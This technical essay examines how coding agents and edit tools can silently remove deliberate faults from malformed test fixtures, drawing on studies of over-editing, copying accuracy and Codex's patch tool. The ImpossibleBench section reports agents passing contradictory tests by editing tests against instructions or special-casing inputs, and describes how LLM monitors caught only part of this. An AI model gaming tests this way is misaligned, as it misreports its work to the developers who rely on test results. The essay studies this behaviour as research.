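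Repeated sessions can make up some of the difference. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examined about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects and found that coverage kept increasing as fuzzing continued. A service that saves its discoveries between sessions could eventually replace a lost exploration seed, but a server that starts each short session with an empty cache starts over from the files in the repository. A project that runs only `go test` can't rediscover the input, because that command doesn't vary its seeds.

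## Experiments on edits that nobody asked for

The risk to malformed fixtures depends on how often agents change them and how much harm each change does. Four experiments come close to measuring how often, though none used malformed fixtures. Two examined how much language models change beyond what a task needs, one asked models for faulty text, and one gave agents tests that contradicted their instructions.

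### Small bugs and large repairs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), a different team from the one behind SeedSmith, studied over-editing in *When Models Edit Too Much*. Over-editing means changing more than the task requires. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python tasks with correct solutions and tests. They inserted one or two small bugs into each solution, such as `<` in place of `<=` or an off-by-one list index, and kept the broken version only if it failed the tests. A model then received the task description and the broken function, and had to return a working one.

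Undoing the inserted bug is the smallest known repair. In half of the tasks it changes a single token (a name, number, operator or bracket), and it never touches more than two lines. Zhu and colleagues compare each model's repair with it:

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted function, G is the smallest repair and M is the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, d(G, C) is 0.01. If the model replaces 21, d(M, C) is 0.21 and the excess is 0.20.

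The average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, counting only repairs that passed the tests. In one function that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Neither a larger model nor more reasoning reliably reduced the excess. In a larger set of 8,195 passing repairs by five models, however, about a third changed no more than the smallest repair did.

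Large scores mostly reflected real over-editing. An annotator checked 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. GPT-5.5 then sorted the 530 most heavily edited repairs into types, and a repair could belong to more than one type.

| Type | Share of the 530 repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Adding JSON parsing and checks for several kinds of input, where one condition was wrong |
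| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adding a legend, a grid and extra lines to a plot |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

These shares describe only the most extreme 6% of passing repairs. Two of the types could still matter to a project with malformed fixtures. Contract drift in a test file could turn separate records into a single array, and the parser would no longer be tested on the format the file was meant to cover. Defensive generalisation can do harm without changing the fixture, by making the parser accept input it used to reject. A negative test would catch this change, which a loop that checks only for crashes would miss.

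Zhu and colleagues wanted the models to remove the fault, whereas the fault in a malformed fixture has to stay. An edit that earned a perfect score in their experiment would therefore ruin the fixture. For example, if `{"id":0,}` were one of their broken functions, deleting the comma would be the smallest repair and its excess would be zero.

Even if the correct edit were no edit at all, the measure would be close to zero for a small edit to a large file. The example has six tokens, so deleting the comma gives an excess of about 0.17. In a fixture of 1,000 tokens, the same deletion gives 0.001. The measure also ignores comments and formatting, so the excess would not change if an agent deleted the space that puts Go's expected syntax error at position 17.

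Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can treat a one-token bug as a sign that the surrounding code is also wrong. Their evidence is that some easily repaired bugs led to large rewrites. Models repaired 87% of the functions with a wrong slice boundary, a bug in selecting part of a list, but the average excess for those repairs was 0.353. The experiment did not test the explanation directly, but if it is right, an agent that corrects one odd value in a fixture may also change others nearby.

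### Unneeded edits in whole repositories

The models in that study returned one short function and had no access to files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines agents working in real repositories. It analyses 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks based on real bug reports, and 932 came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages.

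A large patch may contain nothing superfluous, so Goel and colleagues tested each part of it:

1. Replay the agent's edits and confirm that they produce the submitted patch.
2. Divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and find the step that wrote each block.
3. Undo one block and leave the others in place.
4. Rerun the task's tests. The block is needed if a test fails and unneeded if they all pass.

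They illustrate this with a function that should return nothing when given an empty date but raises an error instead. Suppose the agent's patch contains the fix, an extra type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. A test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four changes is needed.

By this test, agents and human developers wrote about the same proportion of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the code blocks in the average agent patch were needed, compared with 86% in developers' patches for the same tasks. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three versions of Gemini Flash left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 80% for agents and 79% for developers. Agents changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers on SWE-bench Verified, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation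 (13%).

The order reverses under a stricter check. Tests miss some useful behaviour, so Goel and colleagues had a model write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran the scripts with and without each apparently unneeded block, and counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Agents scored 92.5% on this measure and developers 97.0%. The measure favours developers because their own patches are the standard. When a block counted as needed if it changed behaviour in any way, agents scored 97.8% and developers 97.0%.

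Models with similar success rates can also differ widely in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, so better models will not necessarily leave unrelated files alone.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while building the fix and only 4% while exploring or debugging. Few of these edits were leftovers that the agents forgot to remove. An agent that repairs a fixture because it mistakes the deliberate fault for part of the problem would be making the same kind of edit, since it would see the repair as part of the solution.

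The method would suit fixtures well when an agent's repair makes no test fail. If an agent closes a bracket in a malformed file and no test depends on the error, restoring the file leaves every test passing, and the repair counts as unneeded. But the comparisons with developers cover only program code, so they leave out changes to malformed fixtures. Goel and colleagues classified anything in a test or `testdata` folder as a test edit and most other JSON files as configuration.

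### Test files that the score ignores

SWE-bench Verified gives almost no information about damage to fixtures. Agents changed a test file in 81.5% of the successful patches, but the benchmark's script resets test files before grading. An agent could therefore correct every malformed file among them and still get full marks.

The reset script leaves some test files alone, and these contained 2,023 of the 11,640 blocks that agents changed in test files. Damage to one of those files could lower the score if a task's tests read it. Goel and colleagues studied only successful runs, so their data would not include a run that failed for this reason. DeepSWE does not reset test files, and 449 of its 2,889 test blocks counted as needed, so a damaged fixture could affect a DeepSWE score.

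It is unclear how many of the test edits touched stored data. About 75% of the blocks on SWE-bench Verified added or changed a test function, 10% changed only import lines, and 15% (1,759 blocks) added or changed what Goel and colleagues call helpers or fixtures. In Python testing, "fixture" often means a function that prepares a test, so this last group is probably mostly code. Some of its blocks are also additions, which cannot damage an existing file. The number of altered data files is therefore likely far below 1,759, and the number of altered malformed files is likely lower still.

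Some models edit test files much more often than others. GPT-6 Astra edited them in all 400 of its successful patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. A project that switches models may therefore see many more or many fewer changes to its test folders.

Many of these edits were useful. Goel and colleagues used mutation testing on 271 tasks, inserting 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had patched. The tests that agents added or edited caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the original tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. A rule against editing test files would lose this benefit. But the experiment measured detection in newly patched code, while repairing a fixture reduces detection in old code that nobody is working on.

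### Writing faults on request

Models may also have trouble producing faulty text on request. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that go against what models usually learn in training. Of its 1,012 prompts, 86 call for deliberate flaws in the text. One requires a three-sentence explanation of why people stop at red lights, with one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. Language models graded the answers, and their grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

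| Model | Score in English | Score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 88.37 | 74.42 |
| GPT-5-high | 83.72 | 81.40 |
| Claude-4-Opus-Thinking | 83.72 | 72.87 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.29 | 61.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.96 | 27.13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 13.95 | 8.53 |

The two Qwen models in the table are the same size, but the "Thinking" version reasons at length before it answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to training examples that are almost always clean and correct, and they argue that reasoning helps a model override the habit it learned from them. The scores fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it by varying the training data.

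The scores are also imprecise. Half of the prompts are in Chinese, so each English score is based on 43 prompts, and a single prompt changes it by 2.3 points. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, including several in the study by Goel and colleagues. The scores show that models once differed greatly at this task, but they are not a good basis for choosing a model now.

The main difference from the fixture case is that every prompt told the model to make mistakes, and usually how many. An agent that opens a malformed fixture may have no such instruction, which makes its task harder because it has to infer from a file name or a nearby test that the fault should stay. Its task is also easier in one way, because it can preserve a fault by leaving the file alone, whereas the models in this experiment had to invent one. The scores are most relevant to an agent that has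 to write a new malformed fixture. If it produces valid JSON instead without saying so, the new test file won't contain the fault it was meant to have.

A second part of the benchmark covers faults that the user does not mention. In one question, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total output over 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out the problem. Claude-4-Opus-Thinking, which did well at writing flawed text, scored only 29.63 on such questions in English, and the best score was 65.9. Skill at writing faults on request evidently did not make a model likely to mention one it had found. With a fixture, it would be safest to mention the fault, since a developer could then explain that it is deliberate.

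### Changing the test to match

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) offers the closest measurement of how often agents change a failing assertion instead of restoring the fixture. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and alters the tests so that they contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version makes a single expected value wrong, and the "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one. An agent that follows the specification has to fail, so every pass shows that the agent violated the specification or tampered with the tests.

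The agents could read and edit the tests but had instructions not to change them. They had up to ten attempts, with feedback on failed tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the conflicting ones. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Agents achieved some of these passes without editing a test, since they could also write code that recognises the test's input or an object that compares as equal to anything. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the passes by Claude models came mainly from changing the tests, which suggests that Opus 4.1 edited tests in roughly 40% of all tasks. GPT-5 used a wider mix of methods, each accounting for at least 14% of its passes, so it may have edited tests in as few as 8% of its tasks. Both figures are approximate because the breakdown by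 method combines two versions of the agent software.

These rates come from 2025 models and don't predict the rates for current ones. Among those models, the more capable ones generally passed more of the impossible tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7.

An agent that has repaired a fixture can restore the file and make the test pass again, whereas the impossible tasks could not be passed honestly. This difference should make editing the assertion less common with fixtures. However, few developers forbid agents to update tests. Some agents in the experiment edited tests despite a direct instruction and a clear specification, so it is reasonable to expect agents to do the same in ordinary work, where they have neither, but the experiment gives no basis for a percentage.

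Restricting access to the tests helped in part. When *ImpossibleBench* made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by changing them, though other ways of cheating still worked. Hiding the tests brought passes close to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Using other models to review the agents' work was less dependable. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks span several files.

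### How much instructions to preserve help

Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of asking a model to change less code. Their normal request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a second run added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting. The models with the highest excess improved most. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, which was already low, went from 0.070 to 0.056.

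Stricter wording reduced the excess further on Qwen3-14B, the only model on which they tried it.

| Instruction | Repairs that passed the tests | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| No request to preserve code | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

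None of these instructions would necessarily protect a malformed fixture, because deleting the comma from `{"id":0,}` changes only one line and keeps nearly all of the original. Models told to preserve code still fixed the inserted bugs. Averaged over the 50 combinations, the share of successful repairs rose from 81.5% to 83.7% with that instruction. The user wanted those repairs in the experiment, but the result also means that a general request for small edits does not discourage a model from correcting something it takes for an error. Such a request should do more to protect a fixture in a file that the agent is rewriting for another reason.

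Training for small edits has the same limit, because it still teaches the model to find the fault and remove it. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess for each working repair and −0.2 for each failed one, so a repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failure. On kinds of bugs absent from its training, the model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when the reward depended only on passing tests.

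Instructions also seem to work less well in whole repositories. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. With a strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test, it passed 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%, and that of Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. Goel and colleagues planned to test a preservation instruction themselves but did not, and they cite a study by Luo and others in which requests for minimal patches barely helped at repository level. The one-third reduction was therefore measured only on short functions, and an agent in a large project may well respond less.

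The strict prompt gives the agent an alternative to forcing a pass, which would be useful for fixtures. An agent that has repaired a malformed file might wrongly report that the negative test is flawed, but a developer would still learn of the conflict from the report before anyone changes the assertion.

### Removing unneeded edits afterwards

Goel and colleagues tried two main ways of cleaning up finished patches on SWE-bench Verified. In a self-audit, a model was given the bug report and its own patch, had to justify every change, and dropped those it could not justify. For a few models, a closely related model did the audit instead. In pruning, a program reverted one block of the patch at a time and kept the reversion if the tests still passed. One version of pruning ran only the tests the agent had used while working, and another also ran the repository's existing tests.

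| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks found | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit covered 6,345 patches, but pruning could be used on only 2,495, mostly because the other runs had no separate test command that the program could reuse. Removing a block only when both methods agreed was about as precise as the self-audit and found 27% of the unneeded blocks. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed made almost no difference, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

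All of these figures are for program code. A self-audit might catch a fixture that changed as a side effect of other work, since the agent couldn't justify the change. It is less likely to catch a repair, because an agent that mistook a missing bracket for an error can justify the edit by saying the file was invalid, and the audit gives it no new information about the file's purpose.

Pruning does not depend on how the model interprets the file. When no test reads the error in a fixture, undoing the repair changes no test result, so the pruning program would restore the malformed file. Its low precision matters less for fixtures than for code, because wrongly undoing part of a fix can break the fix, whereas restoring a test file to its earlier state usually does little harm.

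Pruning fails, however, if the agent has also changed the assertion to match the repaired file. If the program restores only the file, the edited test fails because the parser rejects the input. If it restores only the test, the original assertion fails because the file is now valid. Each change looks necessary while the other remains. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that undoing blocks one at a time can mislead when two blocks depend on each other. The program would have to undo both changes together to expose this pair, and the original negative test would then pass again.

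## Experiments on copying unusual text exactly

A model can accidentally change text whenever it has to write it out again, for example when an agent splits a large file or rewrites a whole file to change one part. Four papers from 2026 measured how accurately models copy text, and in one of them the models also replaced some of the words. None of the papers used malformed files, so applying their results to fixtures is partly inference.

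### Copying one token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces ranging from a single character to a whole word. To continue a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software picks one of the highest. Copying works the same way, so the software has to pick the right token at every step. If it did so 99.9% of the time, independently at each step, a copy of 100 tokens would be perfect 90% of the time and a copy of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time.

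A token can also obscure how many characters it contains. *Copying under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a string of 300 b's, which one common vocabulary encodes as 75 copies of the token `bbbb`. A model that writes only 74 copies leaves out four letters.

### Strings of two symbols

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus to copy strings that contained only two symbols. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, with 50 in each of five length bands, and a copy counted only if every symbol was right. Accuracy fell with length for all five models, often to well below 50%. The models also made mistakes when turning lists of 200 to 500 numbers into Python lists, a task closer to an agent's work. The numbers in each list repeated in cycles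 of two to ten.

Repetition made copying harder for three of the models, even at a fixed length. In another test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of four to ten letters until the string had 1,000 letters, then flipped some letters at random. The three models were less accurate when more blocks stayed intact.

Wen and colleagues propose that models mix two methods of copying. In the first, which uses position, the model writes the 500th symbol by looking up the 500th symbol of the source. In the second, which uses context, it searches the source for the last few symbols it wrote and writes whatever follows them. The context method fails when the source repeats itself. In `abcabcabd`, for example, "ab" is followed by "c" twice and by "d" once.

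They found signs of both methods inside a small model they had trained to copy. They did not look inside the five commercial models. The only evidence for those models is that errors increase with length and repetition, as the explanation predicts.

A second experiment tested the role of position more directly. Wen and colleagues trained models that differed only in how they record each token's place in the text. The standard method numbers tokens along a single line. The alternative gives each token a row and a column, so a symbol and its copy on the next line have matching columns. After training on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, the largest models had these accuracies:

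| Approximate length | Standard positions | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

These models have 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the lengths at which they fail do not carry over.

### Long runs of one letter

Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of string: random letters, blocks averaging about 100 identical letters, and one letter repeated throughout. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each kind and length. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but sometimes failed badly on the repetitive strings, writing too many letters, stopping early or returning nothing. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 43 of the 250 strings made of blocks and 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, but always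 gave an answer for random letters.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, reports that Qwen3.5 copied one string of 300 identical letters as 79,984 letters and another as 224. At four letters per token, the longer answer would be 19,996 tokens, just under the experiment's limit of 20,000, so the model may have kept going until the software cut it off.

When copying a single repeated letter, a model can lose its place without writing a wrong letter, so the only difficulty is knowing when to stop. Guo and colleagues prove that some models must fail at this. Their proof covers models that get information about position only through a simple adjustment that stops changing at long distances. After a long enough run, rounding errors prevent one more letter from changing the model's prediction, so a model that correctly writes the last letter will then write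 another.

The proof does not cover the standard position method that Wen and colleagues used, but small models with that method also had trouble. At 1,993 letters, a length within their training range, they averaged 97% on random strings, 81% on blocks and 26% on single letters. The single-letter result varied widely between three training runs.

Guo and colleagues also trained a smaller model that records each token's distance from a marker at the start of the text. It stores the distance as the remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, which first repeat as a set after 5,005 letters (5 × 7 × 11 × 13). This model copied all three kinds of string perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000 letters. Its accuracy on random strings stayed high up to 5,000 letters, then fell to 0.35% at 5,008. The collapse came almost exactly where the remainders start to repeat, which is strong evidence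 that the model used those distances to copy.

### Long passages from documents

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from longer texts and counted exact matches. They are a different team from the one behind *Inverse IFEval*.

| Text to reproduce | Items | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 141 | 33.3% | 41.8% | 56.0% |
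| Passages from scientific articles | 145 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Python code | 229 | 65.5% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| Random keys | 250 | 81.2% | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The contract scores don't measure copying alone, because the model also had to find the right clauses and put them into a JSON structure. The random keys, which imitate the private keys used for secure logins, come closest to a pure copying task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced 248 of the 250. The results are not broken down by length.

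The scoring is also too lenient for some fixtures. It ignores empty lines and, for code, whitespace-only differences. An agent could remove all five whitespace faults from Servo's `wrong_space.rs` and still get full marks.

To study the errors, Zhang and colleagues calculated a margin for each token:

margin = score of the correct next token − highest score of any other token

The margin was usually large where the model copied correctly, and errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. In one case, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied the surrounding text correctly. In another, the model stopped after the first sentence of a longer passage.

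Their remedy, CopyGen, adds a check while the model is writing:

1. It compares the latest output with the source and considers copying once at least five tokens in a row match.
2. It proposes a number of source tokens to copy next.
3. It adds a learned correction to each token's margin and accepts tokens up to the first one that fails.

On three small open models, CopyGen raised the average rate of exact matches from 51.9% to 70.3%, and the rate for random keys from 54.5% to 88.4%. The correction has to depend on context, because one that keeps the model copying the source text can also make it continue past the end of the passage. With Qwen3-8B, adding the same amount to every margin raised accuracy on the keys from 67.2% to only 71.2%, while the learned correction raised it to 90.4%.

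CopyGen needs the model's scores and internal state, so someone using an agent through a company's service generally can't add it. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on long runs of one character. It would probably help less there, because the last five tokens match the source almost anywhere in the run and so don't indicate how much the model has already copied.

### Copying and editing together

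An agent that rewrites a file usually has to change something, such as a name or a path, while copying the rest. Kutomanov tested this by having seven models copy texts of random words while replacing certain words according to rules. For every model, the odds of losing its place in the text were at least 100 times higher at the highest share of words to replace than at the lowest.

Models also changed words that no rule covered. In a separate analysis of GPT-4o mini that Kutomanov describes, 66% of the answers with these unrequested changes still made every requested replacement correctly, so checking only the replacements would have missed the damage. The analysis covered only the 38% of answers whose lines still had the right number of words, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

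Models can drop whole sections from longer files. In a study by Liu and others that Kutomanov cites, GPT-4o translated programs from C to Rust and left out substantial parts of 1.67% of excerpts under 200 lines and 47.4% of excerpts of about 700 lines. GPT-4o is an old model and translation is harder than copying, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would drop text when moving a file.

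### Brackets and nesting limits

JSONTestSuite includes a file of 100,000 opening brackets, which is 33 times as long as the longest string that Guo and colleagues tested. None of the papers used this file, but their results suggest that a model writing it out would very likely produce the wrong number of brackets, though whether that matters depends on the parser.

Suppose a parser accepts up to 1,000 levels of nesting and reports an error at the 1,001st. The tests check only whether the parser accepts or rejects each file.

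| Original file | Copy | What the parser does with the copy | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 opening brackets | 60,000 | Rejects it at the nesting limit | Passes and still tests the limit |
| 100,000 opening brackets | 800 | Rejects it because the brackets never close | Passes but no longer tests the limit |
| 1,001 opening brackets | 1,000 | Rejects it because the brackets never close | Passes but no longer tests the limit |
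| 1,001 matching pairs | 1,000 pairs | Accepts it | Fails, which exposes the slip |
| 1,000 matching pairs | 999 pairs | Accepts it | Passes but no longer tests the highest allowed depth |

Losing one bracket in the third row causes silent loss, even though losing 40,000 in the first row does no harm. The last row matters if someone later introduces an off-by-one bug that makes the parser reject 1,000 levels, because the original file would expose the bug and the copy would not.

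The 100,000-bracket file can also show that a parser has no nesting limit, because without one, enough levels will overflow the stack. A copy works for this purpose only if it is nested deeply enough to crash the parser. A file of 10,000 brackets crashed Xcode, so a copy with 60,000 could expose a similar weakness, but one with 800 probably could not.

The same reasoning applies to fuzz seeds with long runs of one byte. Suppose a seed contains 300 identical letters because an old bug let a program write past the end of a 256-byte buffer. A copy with 224 letters, like the short answer from Qwen3.5, would fit in the buffer, so the test would pass even if the bug came back.

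Most malformed JSON fixtures are much shorter. For example, `{"id":0,,,,,}` has only 13 characters. Errors increase with length, so they are probably rare when an agent copies such a file once, but an agent that rewrites hundreds of these files has many more chances to make an error.

### A rare character in ordinary text

A model might also replace a rare sequence with a common one. Servo's `malformed_json.json` has a string that ends with a single quote, where a double quote is far more usual. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write a double quote, even though the text it is copying supports the single quote. If the two are almost equally likely, the model could write the wrong one.

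This explanation is plausible, but the papers did not test it, and some of their results are evidence against a simple version of it. Random letters are very unusual text, yet leading models copied them almost perfectly. In the error Zhang and colleagues describe, the model replaced "IPv", the usual spelling in names such as IPv4, with the less common "Ipv".

Random letters may be easy to copy because no particular wrong letter is much more likely than the others. A malformed fixture is often ordinary text with one fault, where the obvious wrong answer is the corrected text. The strings with flipped letters tested by Wen and colleagues come closest to this, since each flip breaks a pattern. But they scored only whole strings, so the results do not show whether the models corrected the flips or lost their place elsewhere. A direct test would have models copy pairs of files that differ only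 in one deliberate fault and count how often the fault disappears.

### Copies that bypass the model

All these experiments required the model to write the text itself, and in most of them it did little or no reasoning before answering. An agent can often avoid writing the text itself by using a copy command, splitting a file with a short script, or generating 100,000 brackets with a single line of code.

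When an edit tool replaces only a passage, the model reproduces just that passage, but a copying error can still damage a fixture, for example if the passage includes a neighbouring test string that the model meant to keep. The papers did not measure how often agents rewrite whole files, so their error rates cannot be used to calculate how often agents damage fixtures.

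## How edit tools change bytes: source code and bug reports

Even if the model copies every character correctly, other software can remove the fault from a malformed fixture while decoding the file, showing the text to the model, finding the passage to edit, or encoding the result for saving.

### One invalid byte

The nine bytes `7B 22 61 22 3A 22 FF 22 7D` form a small JSON file, `{"a":"?"}`, where `?` stands for the byte FF. Because FF is invalid in UTF-8, the file is a good fixture for testing whether a parser rejects bad encodings.

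Suppose a tool decodes FF as the Unicode replacement character (U+FFFD, usually shown as a question mark in a black diamond) and saves the file as UTF-8. The bytes change like this:

```
before   7B 22 61 22 3A 22 FF 22 7D
after    7B 22 61 22 3A 22 EF BF BD 22 7D
```

The eleven bytes are valid JSON, so the encoding test has lost its invalid input, even though the model never decided to change it. The old byte can't be identified as FF from the new file, because other invalid bytes produce the same character.

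Other ways of decoding give other results.

| How the tool treats FF | Saved in place of FF | Resulting file |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with U+FFFD | EF BF BD | Valid JSON, 11 bytes |
| Reads it as Windows-1252, where it means ÿ, and saves as UTF-8 | C3 BF | Valid JSON, 10 bytes |
| Drops it | nothing | Valid JSON, 8 bytes |
| Reads and saves the file as Windows-1252 | FF | Unchanged |
| Stops with an error | not saved | Unchanged |

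The first behaviour exists in *pctx 0.1.3*, a published Rust package. It first tries to read a file as strict UTF-8 and, if that fails, falls back to replacement characters, justified in a code comment as a way to handle mixed encodings. This is harmless in a program that only reads files, but an edit tool damages the file when it saves the decoded text.

A loop that checks only for crashes would miss any of the first three changes, and a reviewer might miss them too. If the agent had also renamed the key from "a" to "b", the diff would still show one changed line, as the reviewer expected, because the whole file is one line.

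### How Codex applies a patch

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. The model writes a patch containing lines to remove, lines to add, and unchanged context lines that help locate the change. Around the start of 2026, the tool's code decoded the file as strict UTF-8 and stopped with an error if any byte was invalid, so it could not have updated the nine-byte file. An OpenAI commit from April 2026 mentions a passing test for this kind of error, so the behaviour probably remained.

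The check applies only to updates. When a patch adds a file, the function that writes it does not check whether one with that name already exists, so an agent whose update failed could add the file instead and overwrite the fixture with whatever text it had seen. The tool also cannot create some malformed fixtures. A patch is text, so it can't contain an invalid byte, and the tool ends every line of a new file with a line break, so it can't produce a file that stops in the middle of a line.

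Before updating a file, the tool has to find the old lines in it. It makes several attempts, each more lenient than the one before. OpenAI added the last in a commit titled *fix: handling weird unicode characters in apply_patch*, because patches written with plain hyphens had failed on files with typographic dashes. This attempt ignores whitespace at both ends of each line and treats seven dashes, eight curly quotes and 13 unusual spaces as their plain equivalents.

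The lenient match can remove a deliberate fault. A slightly earlier version of OpenAI's code for reading patches stores each context line twice, once among the lines to find and once among the lines to write. After a match, the tool replaces the lines it found with the lines to write. The file therefore ends up with the patch's version of each context line, even where the original line was different.

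For example, curly quotes are a common fault in JSON that someone has pasted from a word processor. A fixture for that fault might look like this:

```
{
  “id”: 1,
  "name": "old"
}
```

An agent wants to change only the name, but it writes straight quotes in the context line:

```
   "id": 1,
-  "name": "old"
+  "name": "new"
```

The stricter attempts fail and the lenient one succeeds. The tool writes both lines from the patch, and the file becomes valid JSON. The model makes the original copying error, but the tool accepts and saves it. The test in OpenAI's commit replaces the whole line that contains the dashes, so it would not reveal the problem. Lines outside the patch keep their original text, and so does a line included after an `@@` marker only to show where to start looking.

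Matching also catches many mistakes. If the model had left out the comma after the 1, no attempt would have matched, and the tool would have reported an error without changing the file. But the tool can't catch mistakes in the lines an agent adds, because it has nothing to compare them with.

### Line endings and the end of the file

The same code changes the end of some files. If a file has no final line break, `apply_patch` adds one during any update. If a file ends with two line breaks, the tool normally removes one of them, unless the patch itself changes the end of the file.

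The last line of Servo's `wrong_space.rs` deliberately has no line ending, so an update with `apply_patch` would add one and make its test fail. A truncated JSON file containing only `["a` is more vulnerable, because a test that only requires the parser to reject the file would still pass after the same change. The parser would find a forbidden character inside the string instead of reaching the end of the input there, so it may take a different branch.

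Windows programs traditionally end each line with a carriage return and a line feed (CRLF), while most other systems use only the line feed. In September 2025, cnaples79 (2025) proposed a fix for Codex because patched files on Windows could end up with both kinds of line ending. The tool splits a file at the line feeds, which leaves a carriage return at the end of each line, but the lines in the patch have none. The lenient match ignores this difference, so both added lines and context lines end up without carriage returns while the rest of the file keeps them.

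OpenAI merged a version of the fix for Windows on 5 December 2025 and withdrew it six days later, according to its *Commit graph*, which showed no replacement by 5 January 2026. The original proposal would have treated a file as CRLF only if every line break in it was CRLF, so it would not have recognised a fixture that deliberately mixes CRLF and LF. Changed line endings would rarely affect JSON parsers, which treat carriage returns and line feeds between values as whitespace, but they would affect a fixture for a line-ending checker.

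Codex handles a byte order mark (EF BB BF at the start of a file) more safely. It keeps the mark as an invisible character at the start of the first line, so the mark survives if a patch leaves that line out. If a patch includes the line without the character, even the lenient match fails.

These findings apply to Codex's own version of the tool. When developers use OpenAI's models in their own software, the model supplies the patches and the developer's program applies them, according to OpenAI's guide *tools apply patch*, so another product that uses the same patch format may treat bytes differently.

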